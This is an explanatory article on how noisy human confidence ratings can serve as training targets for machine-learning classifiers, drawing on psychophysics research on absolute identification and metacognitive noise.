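# How noisy human confidence ratings should be used as training targets

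## What a confidence rating is and how a model can learn from it

A confidence rating is a number or graded answer that expresses how sure a person is of a judgement, or how probable they think something is. A machine-learning model that sorts patients, documents or images into categories usually learns from examples that people have already labelled, and experts who label data can rate their confidence in each label. It is less obvious how training should use these ratings. The training procedure can try to match the numbers, use only the order in which they rank the examples, or ignore them.

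Suppose a clinician reads two hospital records and judges both patients to be at risk of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a life-threatening fall in blood platelets that the drug heparin can cause. The clinician rates the first patient 0.65 and the second 0.95. *Sparse Multidimensional Patient Modeling using Auxiliary Confidence Labels* (Heim and Hauskrecht, 2015) uses these two numbers to explain a method for training models on patient records. Heim and Hauskrecht argue that clinicians spend most of their labelling time on the record itself, so adding a rating takes little extra time once they have reached a verdict. If the rating is informative, a hospital could train an equally good model on fewer patients.

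### Labels, ratings and their errors

"At risk" is a class label, which only assigns an example to a category. Engineers also call it a hard label and write 1 for "at risk" and 0 for "not at risk". A class label can be an outcome label, which records what happened, such as the result of a later blood test, or a verdict label, which records only the expert's yes or no. The clinician in the example gave two verdict labels.

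A soft label is a training target that gives each class a probability. The clinician's first rating becomes the soft label [0.65, 0.35], meaning 65% at risk and 35% not. A group can produce the same label without anyone stating a probability. *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* describes the simplest method, which divides the votes for each class by the total number of votes, so 13 "at risk" votes from 20 clinicians also give [0.65, 0.35]. The group's label measures disagreement between people rather than one person's doubt, since all twenty clinicians could be certain and still split 13 to 7.

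Even a single person's rating can mean more than one thing. Heim and Hauskrecht define a confidence label as how sure the expert is of the class label, but the experts who supplied their data instead rated how strongly the clinical evidence indicated that the patient was at risk, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scales run in the same direction when the expert calls a patient "at risk" and in opposite directions when the expert calls a patient "not at risk". An expert who is nearly certain that a patient is safe would give a high number for sureness but a low one for risk. Anyone who trains on ratings therefore has to know which scale the experts were using.

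Ratings can contain both random noise and bias. Random noise is variation that averages out over many ratings of the same thing. If the clinician saw the first record again next month, having forgotten it, the answer might be 0.55 or 0.75. Bias is systematic error that remains even after averaging, as when a clinician habitually overstates risk. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) distinguishes the two in its simulations and notes that earlier work on noisy soft labels often used only Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which may not resemble the errors people really make.

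The standard check for bias in stated probabilities is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. For a well-calibrated clinician, 70% of the patients rated 70% turn out to have the condition. Measuring calibration requires many ratings and outcome labels. If a dataset has only verdict labels, we can only compare the ratings with another opinion.

Researchers usually judge the finished model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that scores the two patients 0.65 and 0.95 gets the same credit for this pair as one that scores them 0.10 and 0.11. A doctor who read the scores as probabilities would act very differently on the two sets of scores.

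### Five things to do with 0.65 and 0.95

The most direct use of a rating is as a target. Let r be the clinician's probability that a patient is at risk and p the model's probability. Training then adjusts the model so as to make a penalty, or loss, as small as possible over all the patients. Two losses are common:

Cross-entropy: −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

Squared error: (p − r)²

Both losses are smallest when p equals r, so training pulls the model towards 0.65 for the first patient and 0.95 for the second. With only a class label, r is 1 for both patients and cross-entropy simplifies to −log p, which keeps falling until the model is certain. Avoiding this is one reason to use soft labels. *Capturing expert uncertainty*, a paper on classifying seismic signals from volcanoes, points out that models trained on hard labels learn to give highly confident scores even where the classes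 have no clear boundary.

Cross-entropy against a soft label can also be read as a weighted sum of two losses. *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* (2023) writes the general form as r times the loss for a positive label plus (1 − r) times the loss for a negative one. The first patient is then treated as two entries in the dataset, one labelled "at risk" with weight 0.65 and one labelled "not at risk" with weight 0.35. De Vries and Thierens similarly treat a soft label of 0.75 as roughly equivalent to three positive class labels and one negative label at the same point. By that count, the clinician's 0.65 could carry as much information as twenty class labels, 13 positive and 7 negative, provided that 0.65 is right.

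A rating can also serve as a weight on the class label. Both patients stay "at risk", but the loss is multiplied by 0.65 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Unlike the double entry just described, this method has no copy marked "not at risk", so nothing keeps the model from becoming certain about the first patient. The ratings matter only where the model cannot fit every label at once, in which case labels with higher ratings have more influence.

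Someone who distrusts the numbers can keep only their order and train the model with a ranking loss, which penalises it for failing to score the second patient above the first. *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators* (Nguyen, 2014), a doctoral thesis from the same Pittsburgh group, uses a standard version. If s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores for the two patients, the penalty is max(0, 1 − (s₂ − s₁)), which is zero once s₂ exceeds s₁ by at least 1. The ratings do not appear in the formula, so training would be the same whether the clinician had said 0.05 and 0.99 or 0.94 and 0.95. Heim and Hauskrecht accept this openly. They take the two ratings to mean that the clinician is more confident about the second patient, "with no consideration into by how much".

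Ranking is usually combined with class labels. Heim and Hauskrecht order patients only within a class and learn the classes from the class labels. Nguyen also orders patients across classes, but adds a penalty for getting class labels wrong, because an expert will sometimes give a patient labelled "no" a higher rating than a patient labelled "yes". Two constants weight the two penalties, so an engineer who suspects that the ratings are very noisy can reduce the weight on ranking and rely more on the class labels.

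Binning is a middle option between using the ratings' exact values and using only their order. The engineer groups the ratings into a few ordered categories and ignores differences within a category. With one boundary at 0.8, the clinician's two patients fall into different bins and the model still has to separate them, while a 0.94 and a 0.95 would count as a tie. Nguyen originally used binning to reduce computation. A hundred rated patients yield 4,950 pairs, and this number grows with the square of the number of patients. Sorting the patients into five bins and requiring only that each score fall on the correct side of each of the four boundaries takes just 400 constraints. The expert can also supply the bins directly by answering "weakly agree" or "strongly agree" instead of giving a number, so nobody has to choose the boundaries afterwards.

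Finally, one can discard the ratings and train on the label "at risk" both times. De Vries and Thierens describe this as common practice, largely because most classification methods expect class labels. Colleagues review the cases an expert was unsure about, agree on a label, and drop the score.

### The claim that people are better at order than at numbers

Heim and Hauskrecht reject what they call the most obvious approach, fitting the ratings directly. They write that confidence labels are very noisy in practice because "humans tend to find it difficult to accurately produce exact numerical assessments on objects". They say people are much better at giving "simpler forms of feedback such as class labels or relative comparisons". They assume that a rating's exact value is noisy, but that its position relative to other ratings in the same class is less noisy or not noisy at all.

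Some papers still make versions of this argument. *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* says that accurate confidence values may be hard to obtain and that comparisons are in principle much easier and cheaper to collect. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), a survey, adds that annotators' personal biases lead them to give different values to the same example and, more cautiously, that comparisons "may ameliorate" the problem.

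The support that Heim and Hauskrecht offer is thin, consisting of two citations. The first, Kendall and Gibbons's *Rank Correlation Methods* (1990), is a statistics book on measuring agreement between rankings. The publisher's synopsis lists coefficients, tables and trend tests, and what appears to be an earlier edition has a chapter on paired comparisons, but nothing in the synopsis or that edition's chapter list suggests a study of how people rate their confidence. The second is Stewart, Brown and Chater's *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), whose participants named tones from a known set and did not rate their confidence. It is relevant by analogy because it concerns the general difficulty of placing things on a scale, but extending it from tones to a clinician's confidence rating of 0.65 needs an argument. Nguyen, who made a similar case for ranking a year earlier,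 cited more relevant research on the calibration of probability judgements.

This claim is poorly supported but may still be true. It combines several statements that need different evidence, and some of them could be true while others are false.

The claim that ratings are noisy is the easiest to test, by giving the same person the same case twice and comparing the answers. Noise alone is a weaker objection to fitting a model to the ratings than it may seem. Suppose a clinician's ratings of similar patients scatter around a correct average m with variance v. The expected squared error of a prediction p is then (p − m)² + v. The noise only adds the constant v, so the best prediction is still m. Noise is still a problem when there are few patients, because the model then fits the errors in individual ratings. It can also cause bias near the ends of the scale. For example, a rating that would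 scatter around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.10, but cannot exceed 1, averages about 0.93.

Ratings are also biased, and repeating them cannot reveal the bias. Detecting it requires comparing the ratings with outcomes or with another standard independent of the rater. Bias is a more serious problem than noise for anyone training a model on the ratings, because more data from the same clinician only teaches the model to reproduce the bias more exactly.

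The order of ratings may be more reliable than their values, depending on which kind of error dominates. A clinician who stretches the scale might rate a true 0.60 as 0.65 and a true 0.80 as 0.95, which gets both values wrong but the order right. Training on order removes this kind of bias completely. It doesn't remove a bias specific to one type of patient, such as overrating risk in everyone who has just had heart surgery, because that bias also changes the order. Ranking one clinician's patients against another's is also unsafe if the two use the scale differently.

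Random noise is an intermediate case. If ratings vary independently and are normally distributed around each patient's average with a standard deviation of 0.10, two patients whose averages are 0.30 apart will come out in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and two whose averages are 0.05 apart about 36% of the time. A plain ranking loss treats both pairs as equally informative.

The claim that people are good at relative comparisons is about elicited comparisons, where someone is asked directly which of two patients is more at risk. Heim and Hauskrecht train on derived comparisons, which are orderings inferred from separate ratings. The clinician who said 0.65 and later 0.95 never compared the two records, and the ordering inherits the error in both numbers. Evidence that people compare well when asked to is therefore a much stronger reason to collect comparisons than to convert existing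 ratings into them.

The last statement, that a model trained on order will work better, does not follow even if all the others are true. Training on order discards the size of the gap between 0.65 and 0.95, and if that size is roughly right, the model loses information it could have used. The direct test is to train the same kind of model on the same ratings, once on their values and once on their order, and compare the results on new cases. The result depends on the metric, because AUC does not measure calibration. A model trained on order may have a higher AUC and still produce scores that no doctor should read as probabilities.

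## Experiments on absolute judgement: why people are poor at placing things on a scale

Heim and Hauskrecht draw on research into absolute identification to support their claim that people struggle to give exact numbers. In this laboratory task, a person sees or hears one stimulus from a known, ordered set and names which one it was. The stimuli differ in only one respect, such as pitch or length, and each is normally labelled with its rank in the set. In the first of two experiments by Stewart and colleagues, 120 students each listened to 840 tones from a set of six, eight or ten. After each tone, the student pressed a number key, and the screen then showed the correct number.

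The students did poorly even though they knew how many tones there were, they saw the right answer after every attempt, and people can usually tell two neighbouring tones apart when they hear only those two. People do poorly in much the same way with sounds, tastes, lengths and colours. Their answers distinguish only a few levels, are less accurate in the middle of the range than at its ends, and depend on what came just before.

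### Only a few levels

The classic account is Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). It describes an experiment in which listeners never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. They made many mistakes with fourteen tones spread between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second.

Miller measured performance by the information transmitted, which is how much a person's answer reveals about which stimulus was presented, in bits. Identifying two equally likely stimuli without error transmits 1 bit, four stimuli 2 bits and eight stimuli 3 bits, so transmitting b bits is equivalent to sorting stimuli into 2ᵇ categories without error. As the set of stimuli grows, the information available keeps rising, but the information transmitted levels off. With fourteen tones, 3.8 bits are available, but listeners never transmitted more than about 2.5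 bits, or roughly six categories.

Stewart and colleagues list the limits that other researchers have measured for many kinds of stimuli. The right-hand column below shows some of these limits converted into categories.

| What people judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of perfect categories |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of an odour | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness or sweetness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Frequency of a tone | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3 to 5 |
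| Intensity of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |
| Position of a point on a scale | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7 to 23 |

The highest figure, 4.5 bits for angle, is well above the rest, and another laboratory got only 2.8 to 3.3 bits for the same attribute. The students in the experiment with 840 tones transmitted only 1.26 to 1.52 bits, equivalent to fewer than three categories. Miller's average over the studies he knew was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. A few people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 tones, and Miller said he could not explain how they do it.

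These category counts are another way to express the limits in bits. A person with a limit of 2.3 bits gives answers that scatter around the right one, usually missing by one place and sometimes by two, rather than sorting tones into five clean groups. This scatter is mostly random noise, so the average of the answers can be fairly accurate even though the limit on single answers is low.

Offering people a finer scale does not raise the limit. In an experiment by Hake and Garner that Miller describes, observers judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that occurred. In both versions, the information in the answers levelled off at about 3.25 bits, enough to distinguish nine or ten positions. This experiment is the closest of these to a confidence scale from 0 to 100, and it suggests that a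 single answer on such a scale would distinguish far fewer than a hundred levels. Miller thought the common seven-point rating scale was about as fine as it needed to be.

Spacing tones further apart helps when they are so close that people can hardly hear the difference, but the gains nearly stop once neighbours are easy to tell apart. Brown, Neath and Chater tested three sets of tones, with steps of 3.7%, 5.0% and 7.6% between neighbours, and found almost the same pattern of confusions in all three. In the second experiment by Stewart and colleagues, the steps were 25%, so ten tones ran from 200 to 1,490 Hz. Listeners transmitted 1.41 bits, about what others had managed with steps of 12%.

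Adding stimuli to a set, by contrast, makes the old ones harder to name. Lacouture and Marley found that people could identify two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when those were the only two in the set, but did much worse when the same two were part of a larger set. A listener who can name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another cannot name all ten in a session that combines them, so poor hearing does not explain the difficulty. Stewart and colleagues conclude that people mainly have trouble attaching the right number to what they have perceived, although they acknowledge an analysis by Nosofsky in which perception also became noisier as the range widened.

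### The middle of the range and the previous stimulus

Accuracy plotted against rank gives a U-shaped curve, which psychologists call the bow effect. Much of the effect arises because people can err in only one direction on the lowest and highest tones, but in both directions on the middle ones. Correcting for this greatly reduces the bow. Practice does not remove it. A preference for the end keys does not explain it either, since students in the experiment with 840 tones used the middle keys more than the end ones. They also tended to rate low tones too high and high tones too low.

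The effect of earlier trials is harder to explain. Answers shift towards the stimulus on the previous trial (assimilation) and, more weakly, away from the stimuli on the few trials before that (contrast). *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes* (Stewart and Chater, 2003) reports that, with ten tones, listeners underestimate the highest tone by about one place if it follows the lowest, and by about half a place if it follows the fifth.

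These effects appear in individuals, not just in averages over many people. Of the 119 students whose data Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 showed the bow, assimilation and contrast together. Assimilation occurs even without a stimulus. Ward and Lockhead asked people to guess numbers with nothing to see or hear, and told them a "correct" answer after each guess. Each guess leaned towards the answer they had last been told.

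Two more results from the experiment with 840 tones show how much the previous tone helps. In the sets of ten, students were right more than 98% of the time when a tone was the same as the one before it. And although they could hardly sort tones into three categories, they almost always knew whether the pitch had gone up or down. Only 1.2% of all answers went in the wrong direction, with a number above the previous correct answer for a lower tone or below it for a higher one.

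### The relative judgment model

Stewart and colleagues built their relative judgment model on that contrast. In the model, a listener works out each answer from the previous one in five steps, without any lasting memory of how the tones in the set sound. Most earlier models assume that the listener compares each tone with such a memory.

First the listener perceives the difference between the current stimulus and the previous one. If Xₙ is the physical magnitude on trial n, the difference is

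Dₙ = A ln(Xₙ / Xₙ₋₁)

where A is a constant for the sense involved. When each tone is a fixed percentage higher than the one below, Dₙ is proportional to the number of places between the two tones, so it is convenient to measure it in places.

Traces of earlier differences then contaminate this one:

Dₙᶜ = Dₙ + α₁Dₙ₋₁ + α₂Dₙ₋₂ + …

The weights α₁, α₂ and so on lie between 0 and 1 and shrink with age. Next, the listener converts the result into steps on the answer scale by dividing it by λ, the difference that feels like one step, and adds it to the correct answer from the previous trial, Fₙ₋₁. Noise enters during this conversion, and the full response equation is

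Rₙ = Fₙ₋₁ + Dₙᶜ/λ + ρZ

Here Z is a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and ρ is the number of answers still open. A listener who knows that the last tone was number 4 and hears a higher one must choose from 5 to 10, so ρ is 6. The noise is larger when more answers remain. Finally, a set of boundaries turns Rₙ, which can take any value, into one of the permitted answers.

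Suppose a session with ten tones starts with tones 9, 4 and 8. The values that best fit the experiment with 840 tones are α₁ = 0.112, λ = 0.961 and σ = 0.216. On the third trial, the current difference is 8 − 4 = 4 places and the previous one was 4 − 9 = −5. The contaminated difference is 4 + 0.112 × (−5) = 3.44. Dividing by 0.961 gives 3.58, and adding the last correct answer, 4, gives 7.58. The noise has a standard deviation of 6 × 0.216 = 1.30.

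In the fitted model the boundaries are slightly further out than the half-way points, and "8" covers 7.75 to 8.87. The listener therefore answers 8 only about 29% of the time. The answer 7 is slightly more likely, at 32%. Another 23% of answers are 6 or below, and the remaining 16% are 9 or 10.

The example also shows where assimilation and contrast come from. If λ is 1, the response equation rearranges, with Sₙ for the rank of the stimulus on trial n, to

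Rₙ = Sₙ + α₁Sₙ₋₁ − (α₁ − α₂)Sₙ₋₂ − (α₂ − α₃)Sₙ₋₃ − … + ρZ

The previous stimulus has a positive weight and pulls the answer towards itself. Because the weights shrink with age, every older stimulus has a negative weight and pushes the answer away. Models based on lasting memories cannot easily produce this change of sign. The other findings follow from ρ. Averaged over all possible previous tones, a listener has 4.6 possible answers when the current tone is number 1 and 6.6 when it is number 5, so judgements of middle tones are noisier. Larger sets leave more possible answers, which limits the information transmitted. Wider spacing between tones makes no difference because the noise arises in choosing a number.

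Stewart and colleagues tested the role of the previous answer by sometimes giving false feedback about it. In their second experiment, with 19 students, the feedback was wrong by one place on 5% of trials. If people add a perceived difference to the last feedback, this error should carry over into their next answer. Answers shifted by an average of 0.57 of a place in the direction of the error. A shift of a full place would have fitted the model better, and Stewart and colleagues suggest that people also use some memory of the stimulus two trials back.

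In an earlier experiment, Stewart and Chater mixed pure tones with hisses of white noise and asked 20 people to name the loudness of each. When the type of sound changed, the previous loudness had less influence on the answer, but people were right 34% of the time, compared with 36% when the type stayed the same. If that influence were merely a bias on an otherwise absolute judgement, weakening it should have made people more accurate. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if people judge each sound against the previous one.

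### Objections and replies

The model assumes more noise when more answers are possible. Nine answers are possible after a jump from tone 1 to tone 10, compared with five after a jump from 5 to 10, so the model makes the longer jump noisier. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, showed that the published version therefore predicts low accuracy when a very large stimulus follows a very small one, or the reverse. Real data contradict this. In Lacouture's experiment with line lengths, accuracy was highest after the largest jumps. They could adjust the model to fit this result, but the adjusted model then mispredicted how often people confuse neighbouring stimuli. They concluded that the model fits data on average but makes wrong predictions in detail.

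In reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (Stewart, 2007) confirmed the effect in four data sets from different laboratories. Stewart then refitted the model to every individual trial instead of to summary graphs. The model now predicted higher accuracy after the largest jumps than after medium-sized ones, partly because the largest jumps always end at the edge of the range, where there is less room for error. It still underestimated the effect. Predictions improved with a modified model in which someone who hears tones 9, 1 and 10 in a row sometimes compares the 10 with the 9, two trials back.

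Stewart acknowledges a problem with this repair. If people can compare a stimulus with the last one or the one before, they might compare it with any earlier one, and a model that allows this has lasting memories of the stimuli after all. He suggests treating the rival theories as ends of a continuum of how long such memories last. There is independent evidence that they last for some time. When Ward and Lockhead made all the sounds louder or softer from one day to the next, people's answers still leaned towards the previous day's numbering.

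A second argument concerned uneven spacing. If stimuli 1 and 2 are far apart but 2 and 3 are close, the same perceived difference can equal a full step between labels in one part of the set and less than a step in another, so a listener needs to know how the set is laid out. Scott Brown and colleagues argued that this knowledge is absolute. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews (2009) replied that the listener could learn a look-up table of which differences lead to which answer after each previous label, without remembering how any stimulus sounds on its own. Their model fitted the uneven data about as well as SAMBA, a rival model in which people judge stimuli mainly against remembered end points. By then the disagreement was partly about whether a learned layout counts as an absolute memory.

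Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, more directly asked people to make relative judgements. Sixteen students saw one of eight lines at a time, each 16% longer than the next shorter one, and reported how many sizes it was from the previous line, from 0 to 7. They did badly, and for the larger jumps they were no more accurate than guessing, which would give 12.5% correct. When a line was repeated, they reported no change only 35% of the time, although people who name stimuli by rank are typically very accurate on repeats. Adding the reported jumps to the previous line's rank did not reproduce the bow effect either. If anything, accuracy was higher in the middle.

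Guest and colleagues conclude that relative judgement is unlikely to be central to absolute identification. They also had people match a line to one of eight on the screen. The errors in this task did resemble those of absolute identification, which favours models with a stored memory of each stimulus. But they concede that the comparison in Stewart's model may happen without awareness, and that their feedback gave the size of the jump, which is less useful than the rank. In addition, the students who judged differences had to say how big the difference was, never which line was longer. Their results are evidence that people judge the size of differences badly, but have little bearing on whether people can put two things in order.

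Neither side has clearly won the dispute. SAMBA explains a wider range of results, including how long people take to answer, but it matches their high accuracy on repeated stimuli only by assuming that they judge relative to the previous stimulus on 62.5% of trials. Guest and colleagues think that figure is too high. The disagreement matters less for collecting ratings than for correcting them, since both sides accept that single answers carry little information and are influenced by the previous item. If people have a lasting internal scale, one fixed correction per rater might remove much of the error, but if they judge mainly by comparison, the meaning of a "70" changes with the case before it.

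### From tones to confidence ratings

A clinician rating confidence has a different task from a student naming tones. Patient records vary in many ways, no one knows the correct rating for a single patient, and the clinician usually gets no feedback. Each difference affects which results from the tone experiments we can reasonably apply to confidence ratings.

The limit of a few usable levels is the safest of these findings to apply to clinicians. It appears for nearly every attribute that psychologists have tested, and a scale of 0 to 100 does not raise it. It also seems to arise largely in choosing a number, which a clinician also has to do. The exact count does not carry over, because Miller found higher limits for stimuli that varied in more than one way. People could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, and about 150 sounds that varied in six ways, though they rated each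 of the six separately. Eriksen's experiment is closer to a clinician's single rating, because size, brightness and hue varied together and all indicated the same answer. Observers transmitted 4.1 bits, or about 17 categories, compared with an average of 2.7 bits, or six to seven categories, for one attribute alone. A record in which several signs agree might likewise support finer ratings than a single tone does. No one can calculate the number of levels for confidence in the same way, because the calculation needs a correct answer for every item.

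Dependence on the order of presentation probably carries over too, though its strength is less certain. Outside the laboratory, Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, report that individual reviewers' ratings depend on their earlier ones, using 2.2 million ratings of businesses on Yelp and 4.2 million of films and television on Amazon. Restaurants and films, like patient records, have many aspects to judge, and reviewers are not given a correct answer. However, reviewers choose what to review and when, so some of the link between successive ratings may come from their choices or moods. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, argue that people cannot use an absolute rating scale at all and instead rely on recent reference points. Their remedy is to remove the influence of recent items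 from the ratings afterwards.

The experiments with tones and hisses give a reason for caution in applying these results to confidence ratings. Carry-over was weaker between unlike sounds, and many consecutive patient records in a pile may also be unlike. In another experiment, Stewart and Chater played a tone to one ear and a hiss to the other and asked which was louder. The previous pair influenced the answer only if each kind of sound stayed in the same ear, so they infer that the effect arises early in the auditory pathway. An effect that arises there is not evidence about confidence in a diagnosis. Sequential effects probably have several causes, and only some of them could operate when a clinician reads a file. Experiments on confidence are needed to establish whether one rating carries over into the next.

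The lack of feedback probably makes the problem worse. Stewart and colleagues modelled this case by assuming that people treat their own last answer as correct, so Rₙ₋₁ replaces Fₙ₋₁ in the response equation. An error in one answer then carries into the next. In a simulation of 100,000 trials with ten stimuli, removing feedback cut the information that answers carried about the current stimulus from 1.23 bits to 0.73. The information they carried about the previous answer rose from 0.05 bits to 0.82, so the simulated answers reflected the previous answer slightly more than the current stimulus. Those figures come from the model, but experiments have also found that people's answers depend more on their own previous answers when they get no feedback.

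An engineer can easily guard against this by shuffling the cases separately for each annotator. If everyone rates the cases in the same order, the neighbours of each case distort everyone's rating of it in similar ways, and averaging over annotators leaves a bias. With a different order for each annotator, most of that distortion becomes random noise.

We can only assume that other findings apply to confidence ratings. Even in the laboratory, contrast with older items disappears when there is no feedback, and answers then lean towards older stimuli too. The bow effect may not apply because the ends of a set of tones are just the lowest and highest tones in use, whereas the ends of a confidence scale mean certainty, and a clinician may avoid or favour them for reasons unrelated to perception. The tendency to rate low tones too high and high tones too low also does not establish that clinicians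 overrate small risks and underrate large ones.

The evidence here supports the claim that people are better at order than at numbers, but only for direct comparisons. Students comparing a tone with the one they had just heard got the direction of change wrong in 1.2% of answers. An order worked out from separate answers about each tone would be wrong far more often. If two answers scatter independently with a standard deviation of 1.3 places, as in the worked trial, about 9% of all pairs of different tones in a set of ten would come out in the wrong order, and about 29% of neighbouring pairs would.

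## Experiments on confidence ratings: how much noise the act of rating adds

In a typical experiment on confidence, a person briefly sees an unclear picture, decides which of two things it shows, and rates how sure they are. The experimenter knows the right answer and can collect thousands of decisions from each person, and so can estimate how much noise the rating adds to the noise already in the decision.

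### From evidence to a rating

Most of this research uses signal detection theory, in which each picture gives the viewer some amount of internal evidence, x. Suppose a striped pattern tilts either left or right. The evidence averages 0.75 for right-tilted patterns and −0.75 for left-tilted ones, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in both cases. The viewer answers "right" if x is above a boundary at 0 and "left" if it is below. The viewer's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Here d′ is 1.5, and the viewer answers correctly 77% of the time.

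To rate confidence, the viewer compares x with additional boundaries on each side of 0. If both tilts are equally common, the probability p that the pattern tilts right satisfies log[p/(1 − p)] = d′x. When d′ is 1.5, evidence of 0.73 justifies being 75% sure, and evidence of 1.96 justifies being 95% sure. A viewer who puts the boundaries in the right places and keeps them there is perfectly calibrated.

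Even this viewer's ratings vary a lot. If the same right-tilted pattern appears twice, x might be 1.75 the first time and −0.25 the second, each one standard deviation from the average. The viewer would first be 93% sure of "right" and then 59% sure of "left". Both ratings correctly describe the evidence the viewer had each time, so using the scale more carefully would not remove the variation.

The boundaries can also move. A viewer who needs evidence of 1.96 to report 95% on one trial may need 2.5 on another. Psychologists call this criterion noise, and use the term "metacognitive noise" for noise that affects the rating but not the decision.

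Experimenters separate the two kinds of noise by calculating sensitivity twice. The first calculation uses only the decisions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H and F are the proportions of right-tilted and left-tilted patterns, respectively, that the viewer calls "right", and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The second calculation counts an answer as "right" only if the viewer was, say, at least 95% sure. With a fixed boundary at 1.96, H falls to 11.3% and F to 0.34%, but the sensitivity, which is the difference between their z values, is still 1.5. If the boundary varies with a standard deviation of 0.75, the total noise is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, and the sensitivity falls to 1.5/1.25 = 1.2.

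Researchers usually combine all the rating levels into one estimate, meta-d′, and divide it by d′ to get the M-Ratio, which is 0.8 in this example. A value of 1 means that, under the model, the ratings lose none of the information available to the viewer.

### How large the rating noise is

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) analyses a data set in which 70 people each gave 3,000 confidence ratings on a four-point scale. Their average meta-d′ was 1.14. *How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2023) reports an average accuracy of 75% for what appears to be the same experiment, in which people judged whether a grid held more Xs or Os. That accuracy implies a d′ of about 1.35, and so an M-Ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) of roughly 0.85. The ratings therefore kept most of the information in the evidence.

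In the signal-detection model, such a loss also puts more ratings in the wrong order. With d′ at 1.5, a viewer with no rating noise would rate the right decision higher in about 73% of pairs made up of one right and one wrong decision. With an M-Ratio of 0.8, the figure is about 69%. In this example, noise in the evidence causes far more misordering than noise in the rating. But the balance can differ between tasks. *Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making*, a conference abstract, reports that noise in the decision and rating steps sometimes exceeded the noise in the evidence.

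Rating noise also varies along the scale. In *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2021), 20 people judged the tilt of striped patterns 2,800 times each and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. The scoring rule rewarded honest ratings, because the expected score, 2rs − r², is highest when the rating r equals the real chance of being right, s.

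Shekhar and Rahnev then moved the cut-off between "low" and "high" confidence from 51 to 99, recalculated meta-d′ each time, and found that meta-d′ fell as the cut-off rose. They found a similar drop at the highest cut-off in five earlier data sets with four-point scales. Very high cut-offs leave few errors to count, which can bias the estimate. When they removed the affected cut-offs, the decline became smaller. It disappeared for the faintest patterns but remained for the two clearer kinds.

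They explain the decline by proposing that the boundaries between confidence ratings move more the further they are from the decision boundary. In their model, each rating boundary's distance from the decision boundary follows a lognormal distribution, so the typical error is a fixed percentage of that distance. This model fitted better than one with fixed boundaries or one in which all boundaries moved by the same amount, although for some people the three models fitted almost equally well.

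Suppose a rater's typical error is about 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the rater is otherwise well calibrated. About two-thirds of the time, a case that should be rated 0.65 would get a rating between 0.61 and 0.70, one that should be rated 0.80 would get between 0.74 and 0.87, and one that should be rated 0.95 would get between 0.90 and 0.98. Ratings near the top are no noisier than the rest when measured as probabilities, but they are much noisier in log-odds. An engineer who converts ratings to log-odds and fits them with squared error would therefore give the noisiest ratings great influence. Under the same model, the rater would put cases that should be rated 0.90 and 0.95 in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, but would almost never do so with cases that should be rated 0.65 and 0.95.

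Errors that consistently point the wrong way can do more damage than random errors of the same size, many of which would cancel out. To test his measures, Rahnev altered a few ratings, subtracting one point when the decision was right and adding one when it was wrong. Altering 2% of trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% reduced it to 0.72.

### Whether the loss is really rating noise

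Some of what looks like noise may be a systematic way of judging. In a 2023 paper, Shekhar and Rahnev compared 14 models of confidence on three data sets, with 59, 20 and 45 people. The lognormal model fitted best in the first two. In the third, where people judged the direction of moving dots at eight levels of difficulty, the best model was one in which people count only the evidence for their choice. A new model fitted all three data sets better. It combined lognormal noise with a tendency to be more confident when the picture is clearer, beyond what the evidence for the choice justifies.

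If experts judge cases in similar ways, their ratings would be biased for certain cases, which would distort even the order of the ratings. A clinician might be too confident about a patient with many signs of illness and equally many against it, or about any patient with a detailed record.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether the noise is specific to confidence. They recruited 319 people to judge which of two squares held more dots. In one condition, participants also rated their confidence as below or above 75%. In others, they gave no rating, but a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct, or would earn three points instead of one. Choosing against the cue makes sense only for someone who is at least 75% sure from the dots alone, so this decision requires the same 75%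 boundary as the confidence rating.

Estimated noise did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because each comparison involving confidence used only 68 to 89 people, with 100 to 150 trials per condition. Still, it implies that much of the noise comes from judging whether evidence is strong enough to pass a boundary away from the middle. Verdict labels can require the same judgment. A clinician told to flag every patient whose risk exceeds 20% has to keep that boundary consistent, as someone using a rating scale does.

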